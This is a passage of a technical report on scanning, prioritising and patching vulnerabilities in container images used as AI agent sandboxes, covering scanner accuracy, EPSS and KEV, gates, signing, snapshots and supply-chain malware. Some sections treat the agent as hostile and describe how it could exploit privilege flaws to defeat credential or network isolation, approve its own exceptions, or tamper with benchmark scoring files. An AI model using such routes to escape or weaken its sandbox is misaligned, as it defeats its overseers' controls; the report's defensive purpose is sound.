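On the Debian images, Trivy and Grype were nearly perfect and agreed on every real vulnerability, so their disagreements in other studies probably come mostly from kernel headers, programming language packages, recent CVEs and different ways of counting. Kernel packages made up 3,304 of Trivy's 4,547 raw findings in these images (73%).

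The weaker Debian results mostly come from bad package data. Microsoft's inventory left out the source package and the Debian release. Amazon's often gave the wrong source package, such as listing `libelf1` as its own source instead of `elfutils`. Docker Scout, by contrast, raised false alarms because it searched for matching text in the notes on Debian's tracker, and it skipped flaws that didn't need an urgent update.

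Even the good tools missed some vulnerabilities in a harder test, which used an image with a record of every package in Debian 12. Trivy found 2,432 of the 2,501 vulnerabilities and Grype found 2,227. They missed the rest because of the version-sorting problem described in the previous section.

On the popular Alpine images, every tool missed at least three quarters of the vulnerabilities, mainly because their database omits packages that nobody has confirmed as affected. Some tools also raised false alarms because they match packages against general product names and version ranges, which don't fit Alpine's version numbers. The tools did much better on an image with every package from Alpine's main repository, finding 86 to 92 of 113 vulnerabilities.

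Alpine's tracker is also incomplete, because it lists a vulnerability for a release only after that release has a fix. It listed no vulnerabilities for one version of the download tool wget, while Debian's tracker listed two for its own release. A short scan report for an Alpine image is therefore weak evidence that the image is safe.

### Is it worth running two scanners?

Kapelinski and colleagues recommend using at least two vulnerability scanners with different databases. Churakova and colleagues similarly suggest using several tools whose results overlap little, to cover more vulnerabilities. According to *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories* (2025), an organisation can either accept everything that any scanner reports, which catches more flaws but brings more false alarms, or accept only what all its scanners report, which brings fewer false alarms but misses more flaws.

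Whether a second scanner helps depends on the image. For the popular Debian images in Bufalino and colleagues' test, adding Grype to Trivy would have found nothing new among the distribution's packages. For the Alpine images, the two together would have found between 19 and 30 of the 78 vulnerabilities, along with 32 false alarms. That could be worthwhile for a team with time to weed out the false alarms, but the scanners would still miss most of the vulnerabilities.

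It is better to choose a second scanner that has done well on the software the first one handles badly than to choose one because its results differ. On the image with every Debian package, Microsoft's tool found 6 real vulnerabilities and reported 197 false ones. Its results would have overlapped very little with Trivy's, but adding them would have made the combined report worse.

A second scanner also helps check that the first one worked. Trivy's cache errors left thousands of images without a result, and in Boles's tests Grype returned empty files for every version of one image and for three versions of Alpine. An automated system that treats an empty report as clean would approve all of these images. It should stop on any scanner error and treat an unexpectedly empty report as a failure until someone has looked at it.

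It helps to translate vulnerability identifiers into a common scheme and group installed packages by source package before comparing two scan reports. Otherwise, much of the extra work will be sorting out duplicates.

### Attempts to reconcile the results

Haq, Tosun and Korkmaz (2025) have tried to automate this work in *LUCID*. Their system stores the results of several scanners in a database and uses queries to find out why they differ. The published *LUCID Dataset* contains scan results from February 2023, lists of the packages in each image, and severity ratings from the NVD, Ubuntu and Red Hat. A query can use these data to check, for instance, whether a package that only one scanner reported is in the image.

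Haq and colleagues found that LUCID reduced inconsistencies by 70%. A separate part of the system predicted severity levels with 84% accuracy. The 70% reduction is encouraging, but it measures agreement, which a system can also increase by deleting a real vulnerability that only one scanner found. A more important test would be how many real vulnerabilities the system keeps.

Boles built a database that links records of the same vulnerability in the NVD, GitHub's advisories and OSV. She tested it on the ten vulnerabilities attackers exploited most often in 2023. All ten were in the NVD, but only one was in OSV, and she could find them in GitHub's data only by using the links between identifiers. The database solves the problem of one vulnerability having different names, but it can't show whether a particular image contains the flawed code.

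### Images made for agents

No one appears to have published a vulnerability scan of a collection of images made for AI agents, their tool servers or the benchmarks that test them. Two recent studies are similar but look for other problems.

*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) examined 10,121 servers that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for agents to call outside tools. Its scanner, SCAN-MCP, checks the servers' own source code for security mistakes. The researchers reviewed 150 of its reports and confirmed 124. They didn't scan the images the servers run in, so their results don't cover outdated libraries in base images.

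*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, an auditing tool for agent benchmarks. It inspects container build files and scripts for weak isolation, such as a scoring program that reads files the agent can change. Such a flaw can make a benchmark's scores meaningless, but it has no CVE, and an ordinary vulnerability scan wouldn't find it.

The Docker Hub studies are currently the best guide to agents' images, but they may overstate how much a scan would find. The most reassuring accuracy results are for packages that Debian itself supplies, but agents' images often contain many tools from other sources.

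## Which findings matter in an agent's sandbox, and how are they fixed?

A scan of a typical image lists more known vulnerabilities than most teams can fix at once. Several ranking aids can help teams decide which to fix first, but these aids mostly reflect attacks on servers, so an agent's sandbox needs a somewhat different order.

### Severity, likelihood and known attacks

A CVSS score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. Many teams fix everything that scores 7 or higher, but according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, that rule covers more than half of all published CVEs.

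EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model calculates it from past exploitation and updates it daily (*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, 2026). Version 5 came out in June 2026. Empirical Security, which helps build the model, tested how well it ranks exploited flaws above harmless ones. Version 5 scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4. Guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The model treats published exploit code as a warning sign, but *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploit testing, points out that the model never checks whether the code works.

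The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. An entry is strong evidence of danger, but the catalogue doesn't rank its entries, and a flaw's absence doesn't mean nobody has exploited it. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list, which had 4,599 entries when *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counted them.

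Under CISA's June 2026 directive, the deadline for a fix now depends on whether the flaw is in the agency's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker gains. The worst cases require a fix within three days and a check for signs of a break-in (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). The directive binds only US federal agencies, which in November had three days to patch a flaw in the web publishing system Drupal (Kovacs, *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*, 2026).

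### How much do these aids shorten the list?

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compared CVSS and EPSS for a team that can examine only 5% of new CVEs. The study took 38,368 CVEs from March to December 2025 and reconstructed the scores each one had 30 days after publication. Over the following 180 days, 40 of them entered the KEV catalogue. The top 5% by EPSS (1,919 CVEs) included 16 of those 40, and the top 5% by CVSS included 5.

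CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws have the same score. The researchers had to fill the remaining 1,678 places from 3,743 CVEs that all scored 9.8, so they chose the ones published first. Even the best possible choice would have caught only 9 of the 40.

The result for the first quarter of 2026 was much less clear. The CVSS list included 4 of the 11 flaws that later entered KEV and the EPSS list included 3, but a different choice among tied CVEs could have reversed that order. In both periods, more than half of such flaws were on neither list. The test used EPSS version 4, and version 5 may do better.

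EPSS scores can also change quickly. One flaw in the study, CVE-2025-68613, scored 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 at 30 days. A team that saved the first score and didn't update it would have badly underestimated the danger.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 1,226 entries in CISA's KEV catalog and found that fewer than 20% had scored above 0.5 on EPSS before they were listed. This is weaker evidence against EPSS than it seems, because a flaw can rank near the top and still have a modest chance of exploitation in any one month. However, 22.4% had no EPSS score before they were listed, so EPSS couldn't have helped anyone prioritize them.

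KEV gives a far shorter list. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) found that vendors had reported exploitation of 74.3% of the flaws selected using KEV, compared with 0.5% of those selected using CVSS. It acknowledges that these reports may favour the kinds of flaws that KEV lists.

All this evidence is about attacks in general, and the available data probably underrepresent attacks on sandboxes. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, charts the flaws that attackers tried against decoy machines called honeypots. The flaws it labels for early September 2026 are mostly in Fortinet and Citrix network products. A honeypot that waits for network traffic won't detect an attack that starts when an agent opens a file. A low EPSS score or the lack of a KEV entry is therefore weak evidence that a file-parsing library is safe in a sandbox.

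### Reachability and VEX

Reachability analysis checks whether the software in use can run the flawed code. An application may include a vulnerable library but never call the function that contains the flaw. A team can record the conclusion in a VEX statement, which gives a status such as "affected" or "not affected" and often a reason.

A single reason can sometimes rule out a large share of a scanner's findings. In the Debian images that Bufalino and colleagues tested, for example, most of Trivy's raw findings were in kernel packages. A team that has confirmed these packages contain only header files can mark all those findings as "not affected".

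Other reasons depend on how people use the image and may no longer hold when an agent uses it. The reasons below come from NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Analysis for Container Security*, an example workflow for sorting scan findings. The right-hand column is analysis, not NVIDIA's guidance.

| Reason for "not affected" | Does it hold for an agent? |
|---|---|
| The flawed code is not present | Yes, unless the agent installs it |
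| The flawed code is not reachable | Only if no program the agent can run or write could reach it |
| The flaw requires a certain configuration | Only if the agent can't change that setting |
| The flaw requires another package | Only if the agent can't install that package |
| A compiler protection blocks the attack | Yes, for the copy in the image |
| A perimeter control blocks the attack | Only if the control is outside the sandbox and the attack has to cross it |

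A VEX statement that is correct for a web server can therefore be wrong for an agent running in the same image.

### Sorting three findings

An agent that can run any program can reach more flaws, but many of them give it no new powers. If the defender assumes that everything in the sandbox is hostile, a bug that lets the agent run code adds no risk, because the agent can already run code. Under that assumption, a flaw matters mainly if it lets outside content take over the agent, exposes credentials the agent could not otherwise read, or raises the agent's privileges.

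Suppose a scan of the Python image from the earlier examples finds three flaws. One is in a library that unpacks archives, another lets an ordinary user become root, and the last is in a database server that nobody starts. With typical values under CVSS 3.1, the database flaw scores 9.8, because anyone on the network could exploit it without a password, and the other two score 7.8. The order below puts the database flaw last, though this order is analysis and not an established standard.

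The archive library is the first priority because the agent regularly opens files from strangers. A malicious archive could run an attacker's code without tricking the model, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not help. The attacker could then read the repository and any keys in the sandbox, and send data to any address the proxy allows. If the platform reuses the container for later tasks, the attacker's code could still be there.

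**The privilege flaw usually comes second.** It gives almost nothing to an agent that already runs as root. But if the agent runs as an ordinary user, and a process under another account holds the credentials or enforces the network rules, the flaw could defeat those protections and should move to the top. Root access can also make an escape easier, particularly from an ordinary container. A similar flaw in the host's kernel is a separate, more serious problem.

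**The flaw in the database server matters least.** The server isn't running, so an outside attacker can't connect to it. A hostile agent could start the server and attack it, but would normally gain only the ability to run code it could already run. The flaw matters more if the agent starts the database for a test and the platform exposes its port to other machines. If no project needs the server, the simplest fix is to remove it.

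### Updating and removing packages

Updating usually removes the most findings. In 2019, Kaur and colleagues scanned 44 container images used in brain research and found an average of 460 vulnerabilities in each. Each additional package added an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities. Updating the operating system packages reduced that to 0.6.

The researchers' update script failed on six images. Three used unsupported Linux releases, and two were missing files that the package manager needed. The updates did not break the analyses the researchers tested on the other images. Rebuilding an agent's image on a patched base image is better than updating a running container, because every new sandbox then starts with the fixes.

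The researchers also tried removing unused packages from five images. They ran a sample analysis, recorded which files it opened, and deleted the packages it didn't need. This removed more than 70% of the vulnerabilities in one image but less than 1% in another, where the analysis needed most of the packages. In three images, much of the reduction came from removing compilers and kernel headers. Combining removal with updates reduced vulnerabilities further in two of the five images.

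How a team removes software also affects the scan results. Kaur and colleagues first used a tool that deleted unused files without updating the package manager's records. The scanner was reading those records, so the number of findings didn't change.

A smaller image is only certain to work for the tasks used to choose its packages. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose next command is hard to predict. For example, some Python packages must compile C code during installation. Without a compiler, the installation fails, or the agent downloads a compiler that the image scan never covered.

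### Minimal and hardened images

Distroless images remove more than ordinary slimming does. They contain an application and the libraries it needs, but usually no shell or package manager. They suit a finished server program but not a coding agent, which needs a shell.

A team can still use distroless images for services around the agent, such as the proxy or the program that issues credentials. For the agent itself, an image with Python, a shell and a compiler is more realistic than one with a dozen programming languages, but a project that unexpectedly needs Node.js will require another image or an installation during the task.

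Vendor-hardened images are base images that a vendor strips down, configures more strictly and rebuilds when fixes appear. Some include a shell and package manager, so they can suit agents. The vendor takes over much of the patching, but the team still has to patch the packages it adds.

Buyers should scan these images themselves, because a low advertised count may depend on the vendor's scanner or its VEX statements. Churakova and colleagues ran seven tools on eight images that supposedly had no vulnerabilities, and the tools' averages ranged from 0.1 to 162 vulnerabilities per image. Many of those may be false alarms, but a count of zero from one source doesn't prove that an image has none.

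### Images frozen at old versions

Benchmarks and training environments for coding agents often use a project as it was on a particular date, with the library versions from that time. A newer library can make a test fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work, or remove the bug that the agent is supposed to fix. In a benchmark that uses real vulnerabilities, such as ExploitGym, the flaw may be the subject of the task.

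Scientists have the same problem, because an update can slightly change the results of a calculation. Kaur and colleagues argue that leaving every package out of date is not sustainable. They recommend identifying the packages that affect the results, updating the others, and running tests before the analysis.

The same method should work for many benchmark images, though this is an inference from the scientific case. Maintainers could freeze the project's own dependencies and update tools such as the archive program. They would then check that the reference solution still passes and the original faulty code still fails. Scores from before and after the update may not be comparable, so the new image needs its own version number and digest.

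Some old packages will have to stay. Sandboxes that contain them should have no credentials and only the network access the task needs, so that a successful attack gains very little. They also need a fully patched host, since an old image is no reason to run an old kernel or isolation engine.

### A growing number of CVEs

VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. KIberblick compares this with 48,150 in all of 2025. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reports that FIRST, the organisation responsible for CVSS, forecast only 59,427 for the year in February and raised its estimate in June.

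AI-assisted searching is probably the main cause of the rise in new CVEs. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of them to it, although this is an expert's judgement, not a count. Part of the increase comes from more organisations being able to issue CVE identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock. FIRST's researchers also attribute the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, not to a broad decline in software quality.

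The share of CVEs that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck's figures in KIberblick, so the number of exploited flaws is rising with the number of CVEs. The median time from publication to exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers attribute this year's increase in exploitation mainly to faster attacks on published flaws, rather than to a surge in zero-days (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Leaving an image without updates for three months is therefore riskier than it was a year ago.

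The extra volume also makes the ranking aids less reliable. NIST (2026) no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted a CVE has already supplied one. CVSS already depends heavily on these outside scores. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored them, CVSS caught only 1 of the 40 flaws that later entered KEV, instead of 5.

Since 26 October, the maintainers of curl, a download tool found in many images, have taken low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help. This is a sensible way to handle a flood of minor reports, but defenders may read the details of a curl flaw before they can install a fix.

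### AI-assisted triage and repair

AI can do much of the research needed to sort these findings. NVIDIA's workflow takes a CVE and an image, then uses several agents to read advisories and inspect files. It first runs fixed checks for whether the package is present, which version it is and whether the distribution has backported a fix. A language model handles unclear cases by tracing whether an attacker could reach the flawed code. The workflow then writes a VEX statement, or marks the result "unknown" if the analysis is incomplete.

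NVIDIA tells users to have an analyst check all of the tool's output, and its description of the tool gives no accuracy figures. One optional mode tends to favor reasons such as "code not reachable", so that mode is a poor choice for an agent's image. *FORGE* cites a study in which language models consistently overestimated risk and agreed poorly with experts. Overestimates waste time, but a false "not affected" is worse because it can hide a real flaw from everyone who relies on the statement.

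AI has found far more software flaws than people have fixed. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. By 2 November, its dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 as fixed.

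VulnCheck questions the 94.2% figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, the curl project confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The other nine were still awaiting assessment. These results are compatible with the 94.2% figure, because a report can describe a real bug that the maintainers don't consider a security problem or that somebody else has already reported.

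The low count of fixes is also incomplete. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the number of verified flaws across the whole project at 129,000 or more. Even so, between September and November the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The number of fixes depends on maintainers' time as well as the quality of any suggested patch, so it is weak evidence of how well AI writes patches.

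Hurried repairs can break working systems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, and cites reporting that suggests hurried patching caused them. An image update can also break an agent's tools, so a team should run some of the agent's usual tasks on the rebuilt image before switching to its digest.

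## Where does scanning fit between building an image and running it?

A team should scan an image after building it and before any sandbox starts from it, then keep scanning for as long as a copy is in use. NIST's *Application container security guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017) recommends scanning throughout an image's life and letting only images that meet the organisation's policy move to the next stage, according to Red Hat's *Guide to NIST SP 800-190 compliance in container environments* (2024).

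The stages below follow the Python image from the earlier examples. A team builds it on Debian 13 for a coding agent and runs it on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a cluster of machines.

### From Dockerfile to scan

The build instructions are in a Dockerfile, a text file that names the base image and lists the commands to run on top of it. A checker can read this file in seconds and flag a container that will run as root or a command that copies a key into the image. Many published images would fail these checks. In the ChimangoScan study, 79.1% of images had no dedicated user account, and 19.5% had a possible credential in a file or environment variable. Kapelinski and colleagues recommend enforcing such checks because they take little effort. Some of the checks don't suit a sandbox. For example, 94.1% of images lacked a health check, but that hardly matters if the sandbox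 serves no traffic.

A clean Dockerfile can still install vulnerable or malicious packages. A lock file, which usually includes a hash of each package's files, ensures that later builds install the same code, but not that the code is safe. A coding agent with write access to the repository can change the lock file, so a person should review those changes.

The build should run on a separate, hardened machine. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024) advises against building on developers' own computers, because attackers may have compromised those computers. It also warns that a package from a public repository may differ from the source code its developer wrote. A hardened build machine can't correct that, because it uses whatever package it downloads.

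The build system then writes an SBOM, scans the image and stores both the SBOM and the scan results under the image's digest. The scan covers flaws known that day, with the gaps described earlier. Attackers have compromised the Trivy scanner, so the team should pin its scanner's version too.

### A sample gate

A gate is a set of rules for deciding whether an image may continue. The example below follows the previous section's priorities for agents' sandboxes, so it doesn't depend on CVSS scores alone.

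| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Any flaw in the KEV catalogue | Block |
| A high or critical flaw with a fix, in software that opens outside files, protects credentials or could raise the agent's privileges | Block |
| A working credential in any layer | Block, and revoke the credential |
| No lock file, or a base image without a digest | Block |
| A scanner error, an unexpectedly empty report, or a vulnerability database more than 24 hours old | Block until a scan succeeds |
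| Any other flaw with a fix | Ticket, due in 30 days |
| Any other flaw without a fix | Ticket, with a weekly check for a fix |
| A possible credential that nobody has verified | Ticket, due in two days |

Findings don't count if a reliable VEX statement rules them out, as with kernel flaws in header files. Kapelinski and colleagues advise against blocking a deployment on unverified secret alerts. The median image had 13 such alerts, so they need filtering before they become tickets.

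Blocking a new image leaves the old one in service, so it doesn't by itself make anyone safer. If a rebuild fixes ten flaws but keeps an eleventh from the old image, releasing it is usually better. The gate therefore needs to allow exceptions.

In this example, the image's owner can request an exception, but only a security engineer who doesn't own the image can grant it. In the request, the owner lists one CVE and one package version, gives a reason, and describes a temporary safeguard such as turning off network access. The exception expires after 14 days or when a fix appears, whichever comes first, and the gate then blocks the image again. Podala Narasimha proposes a similar rule for approving an agent's actions, in which each approval covers one exact call and then expires. The agent must not be able to approve its own exceptions, so the gate's rules and exceptions belong in a repository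 it can't write to.

A ticket should stay open until the rebuilt image passes the check that raised it. In *ProdPilot*, Khalid, Asif and colleagues (2026) repeated the original checks on 237 supposedly finished repairs to web projects and rejected 25 of them.

### When the scanner fails

In ChimangoScan, Trivy failed to scan about a fifth of the images, mostly because its cache was locked. A gate that relied on Trivy would have either approved these images unscanned (failing open) or blocked them (failing closed). Giving each parallel scan its own cache and retrying failed scans would probably fix most of these errors.

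A stale vulnerability database is harder to notice than a scanner error, because the scan finishes normally but misses recent CVEs. The gate has to check the database's date as well as whether the scanner reported an error.

For builds, failing closed usually causes little disruption, since the previous image keeps running. But if the scanner is down when the team needs to patch a flaw that attackers are exploiting, waiting for the scanner leaves the flaw in place. A second scanner would help, as would an emergency exception that two people approve and that expires after 24 hours.

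Failing closed is more disruptive when the cluster checks an image before starting it, because an outage of the checker then stops all new sandboxes. It is still the better default, because if the cluster failed open, an attacker who could crash the checker could start any image. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for limiting what agents can change in a cluster also fails closed.

### What a signature proves

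Once the image passes the gate, the build system signs its digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed this image and that it hasn't changed since. A provenance record documents the image's history, including the source code, the build system, and the people and processes that changed it. NIST recommends generating as much provenance data as possible and verifying the inputs and outputs of every build step.

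Signatures and provenance records don't make an image safe. If the team signs an image with a flawed copy of zlib, the signature will still be valid in a year, because the flawed file is the one the team approved. If an attacker slips harmful code into the repository before the build, the build system will sign the result, and the provenance record will correctly list the attacker's change. An attacker who steals the signing key can create a valid signature for any image.

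If the build system signs only images that pass the gate, a valid signature also implies that the image met the team's policy on the day it was signed. The signature remains valid even if a CVE affecting the image is published the next day. To use more current information, the team can sign each scan result separately, with its date, and refuse to start an image without a passing result from the past week.

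### Pinning by digest

A Dockerfile that names its base image by tag can produce a different result each time the publisher moves the tag. Naming the image by digest ensures that the team builds on the files it has tested, even if an attacker takes over the publisher's account and moves the tag to a malicious image.

Pinning a base image by digest also keeps out the publisher's fixes. A base image with Debian's repaired zlib has a new digest, and a build pinned to the old one keeps the flawed copy until someone changes the Dockerfile. A bot can propose the newest digest every day, to be accepted only if it passes the gate and the team's tests.

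Pinning the base image doesn't pin the packages added to it. A command such as `apt-get install` fetches whatever version Debian currently offers, unless the build system reuses a cached layer and skips the command. Picking up fixes therefore requires regular rebuilds without the cache.

Using a tag doesn't guarantee fresh software. The pull request *fix(image): pin dev/warm pods + prepuller to immutable hash tag* describes a cluster of 24 machines that kept starting old local copies of an image after a rebuild, because the tag "latest" hadn't changed. Each machine needed five or six minutes to download the new 27 GB image. The developers solved the problem by giving every build its own permanent tag.

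### From the registry to disposal

The signed image goes into a registry, a server that stores images for the cluster to download. NIST advises scanning stored software for newly discovered flaws and being able to stop its use in builds, depending on how critical the flaws are. The team can scan for new flaws by checking the saved SBOM every night. A registry scan doesn't cover sandboxes that have already started, so the platform also needs a record of which image digest each one came from.

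Admission control is the check Kubernetes makes on a request before acting on it. A rule can require that an image come from the team's registry, be referenced by digest and have a valid signature. Podala Narasimha lists tools for this on the three largest cloud services, including Binary Authorization on Google Cloud. The check ensures that the sandbox starts from an approved image, but the image can still run on a host with an outdated isolation engine.

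The platform applies some protections only when it starts the sandbox. In Podala Narasimha's sample configuration, the agent runs as an ordinary user, has no Kubernetes credentials and can't write to the system's files. It gets 512 MB of temporary space for its work. He recommends a new sandbox for each session, since one that persists across users can carry contamination between them. His paper reports no measurements of how well these controls work.

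Deleting the sandbox removes the packages the agent installed and anything an attacker left there. It can't recover data that has already left the sandbox, and it may not delete saved copies.

### Packages installed during a task

According to NIST (2017), an image can move from development through testing to production without modification. An agent's sandbox, however, can differ from that image within a minute of starting. Engineers call this growing difference drift. The nightly scan covers none of the packages the agent adds.

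The most useful remedy is a package mirror that the team controls. The mirror can check each requested package version for known vulnerabilities before supplying it. If a CVE for a package appears later, the mirror's log shows which sandboxes received that package. The team can also scan the files in a sandbox during a long task, and should always do so before saving a snapshot for reuse.

Podala Narasimha's read-only system files prevent some drift, but the agent can still create a Python environment in its temporary workspace and install packages there. *Configure cloud environments*, Anthropic's documentation for cloud sessions of its coding agent Claude Code, says that packages installed during one session don't carry over to others. This limits how long the packages last but doesn't make them safer while the session is running.

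Drift can also build up from one image to the next. To start a session on new code, Ellipsis, a cloud service for coding agents, takes the repository's most recent image and reruns the setup on top of it, so package managers install only what has changed. This saves time, but the contents may depend on earlier builds as well as the current instructions. Occasionally rebuilding from the base image would remove anything left over from those builds.

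### Warm pools

Starting a new sandbox on Kubernetes takes about a second, long enough to interrupt an agent's work, according to Kubernetes (2026). Its Agent Sandbox extension can therefore keep a warm pool of sandboxes already running and provide one on request.

Sandboxes waiting in a pool don't receive updates. According to the Kubernetes documentation, when a team changes the template to use a patched image, the default setting leaves the old sandboxes in the pool until someone claims or deletes them. In a pool of 20, up to 20 later sessions could start with the old software. The `Recreate` setting instead deletes unclaimed sandboxes as soon as the template changes. Neither setting replaces a sandbox already in use, which can last indefinitely unless the team sets an expiry time.

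The pool treats a sandbox as out of date only if the template's specification has changed. If the template names an image by tag and the publisher moves the tag to a patched build, the specification stays the same, so even `Recreate` won't replace the old sandboxes. Pinning the image by digest helps because the patched build has a new digest, and putting that digest in the template changes the specification.

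### Saved snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's files, and sometimes its memory, that the platform can use to start or resume a sandbox. Providers keep snapshots for very different periods, according to Anthropic's page, OpenAI's Codex documentation, Vercel's *Snapshots*, E2B's *How long does a sandbox live?* and CodeSandbox's documentation.

| Provider | What it keeps | How long |
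|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The container's state after setup | Up to 12 hours |
| Anthropic | Files after setup | About seven days |
| Vercel | Files from a sandbox | 30 days after last use, by default |
| CodeSandbox | Memory, disk and an archive | Memory for 7 days, disk for 14, the archive with no set limit |
| E2B | Files and memory of a paused sandbox | No limit |

A snapshot can be much newer than the software in it. By default, Vercel saves a new snapshot whenever a session stops and starts the next session from it, so yesterday's snapshot may contain a package that the agent installed months ago. Vercel also restarts the 30-day expiration timer each time someone creates a sandbox from a snapshot, so a frequently used snapshot may never expire. A limit that counts from creation is safer. TanStack's *Lifecycle & Snapshots*, the documentation for a sandbox toolkit, describes such a limit,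 with an example that rebuilds the sandbox when its snapshot is more than 24 hours old.

E2B saves running processes too. A process that has loaded a flawed library keeps using it until the process restarts, even if the library's file on disk has been replaced. This affects only sandboxes that the customer chooses to pause. By default, E2B deletes a sandbox when its time limit runs out. The limit is five minutes unless the customer changes it.

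Codex and Claude Code both offer a way to update saved environments. Codex can run an optional maintenance script whenever it resumes a cached container. Claude Code can run a repository's startup commands at the beginning of every session, including resumed ones, but its setup script does not run again when a session resumes. Either the maintenance script or the startup commands could install security updates, though this would slow the start.

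Changing the build instructions may not be enough to replace a snapshot. In *How to force the cloud agent environment to rebuild from scratch*, a thread on the Cursor coding tool's forum, a user changed a Dockerfile and waited about eight hours but still got the old environment. Someone replied that this was a known limitation. After any urgent fix, someone should check the package's version inside a newly started sandbox.

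### A CVE published two days after the scan

The zlib flaw CVE-2026-27171 shows how these delays combine. Suppose the platform keeps each snapshot for seven days, and its setup script installs new packages without upgrading existing ones. The CVE's publication and Debian's fix are real, but the team's actions are hypothetical.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | The team scans and signs the image, and the platform saves a snapshot | The flawed zlib passes, because nobody has published the CVE |
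| 18 February | The CVE becomes public | The next scan with updated data finds the flaw and opens a ticket, since Debian has no fix |
| 23 February | The first snapshot expires | The platform makes another from the same image, with the same flaw |
| 7 November | Debian releases the repaired package | The nightly scan can now name the fix, but the image and snapshot stay the same |
| 9 November | The latest snapshot expires | The team hasn't rebuilt the image yet, so the new snapshot is flawed too |
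| 10 November | The team releases a rebuilt image | Sandboxes that start from the snapshot still have the old zlib |
| 16 November | The last flawed snapshot expires | New sandboxes finally get the repaired package |

For 262 days, rebuilding on Debian 13 wouldn't have helped. Because the flaw lets an attacker waste processor time, the team could have limited how much each command used in the meantime. Once the fix existed, the new image came out one day after the snapshot was renewed, which added almost another week's delay. Deleting the snapshot on 10 November would have avoided that delay.

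Other retention rules would have been worse. Under Vercel's default, the February snapshot would still exist in November if someone had used it at least once every 30 days. A sandbox paused on E2B in February could resume with the old zlib in memory. The snapshot and the sandbox would also both contain the more serious buffer overflow that the same Debian package update fixed.

NIST's advice about stopping the use of stored software should therefore cover these copies too. When the team replaces an image for security reasons, it should delete every snapshot and waiting sandbox that came from the old digest, and set a deadline for ending sessions that still use it.

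### Who patches the provider's base image?

Customers often can't do all of this themselves. Anthropic starts each session in a virtual machine with Ubuntu 24.04 and doesn't let customers replace that base image. Customers can add software with a setup script or run their own image as a container inside the machine. OpenAI publishes a reference version of its universal image, which customers can download and scan.

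Neither company's page gives a schedule for scanning or rebuilding the base image. E2B's changelog mentions "dependency and base image CVE patches", which is evidence of patching but not of how quickly it happens. A customer with strict requirements should ask the provider for its patching deadlines and an SBOM of the image in use.

Public guidance specific to agents is still in its early stages. NIST has been developing security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems since 2025, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). In *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, Vaughan (2026) expected NIST to publish them between late 2026 and 2027.

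## Can scanning detect malicious code?

A vulnerability scan usually misses a new malicious package because the scanner checks for packages with existing records, and nobody has written one for the new package yet. Tools that examine the package's own code do better. In a large test on known malware, the two best tools found about nine in ten malicious packages and wrongly flagged about two in every hundred harmless ones.

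### Why new malware passes a vulnerability scan

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded a version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, that steals passwords and keys. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call many companies' language models in the same way, and some agent frameworks depend on it. If the agent in the Python job had installed this version a few minutes later and someone had then scanned the sandbox, the scanner would have identified the package and version correctly but found no advisory for them. OSV published its advisory on the attack, *MAL-2026-2144*, only after somebody had found the malicious code.

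Records of accidental flaws also come late, but the delay usually matters less because attackers exploit few of them. Malicious code can steal a key the first time it runs, so a record that appears the next day helps only with the clean-up. The usual advice to update can also backfire, because the newest version may be the malicious one.

The LiteLLM attack was a hijack, in which an attacker takes control of a genuine project's account or build system and publishes under its name. Hijacks are hard to avoid because the developer or agent asks for the right package. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on PyPI instead arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. Attackers hope somebody will mistype the real name, which is called typosquatting. In a newer variant, slopsquatting, they register names that language models tend to invent.

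### The Trivy compromise

The LiteLLM attack probably began with Trivy, the vulnerability scanner. Many projects run Trivy through a GitHub Action, a reusable step in an automated build. Builds often select an action by its Git tag, which can be moved to different code, as an image tag can be moved to a different image.

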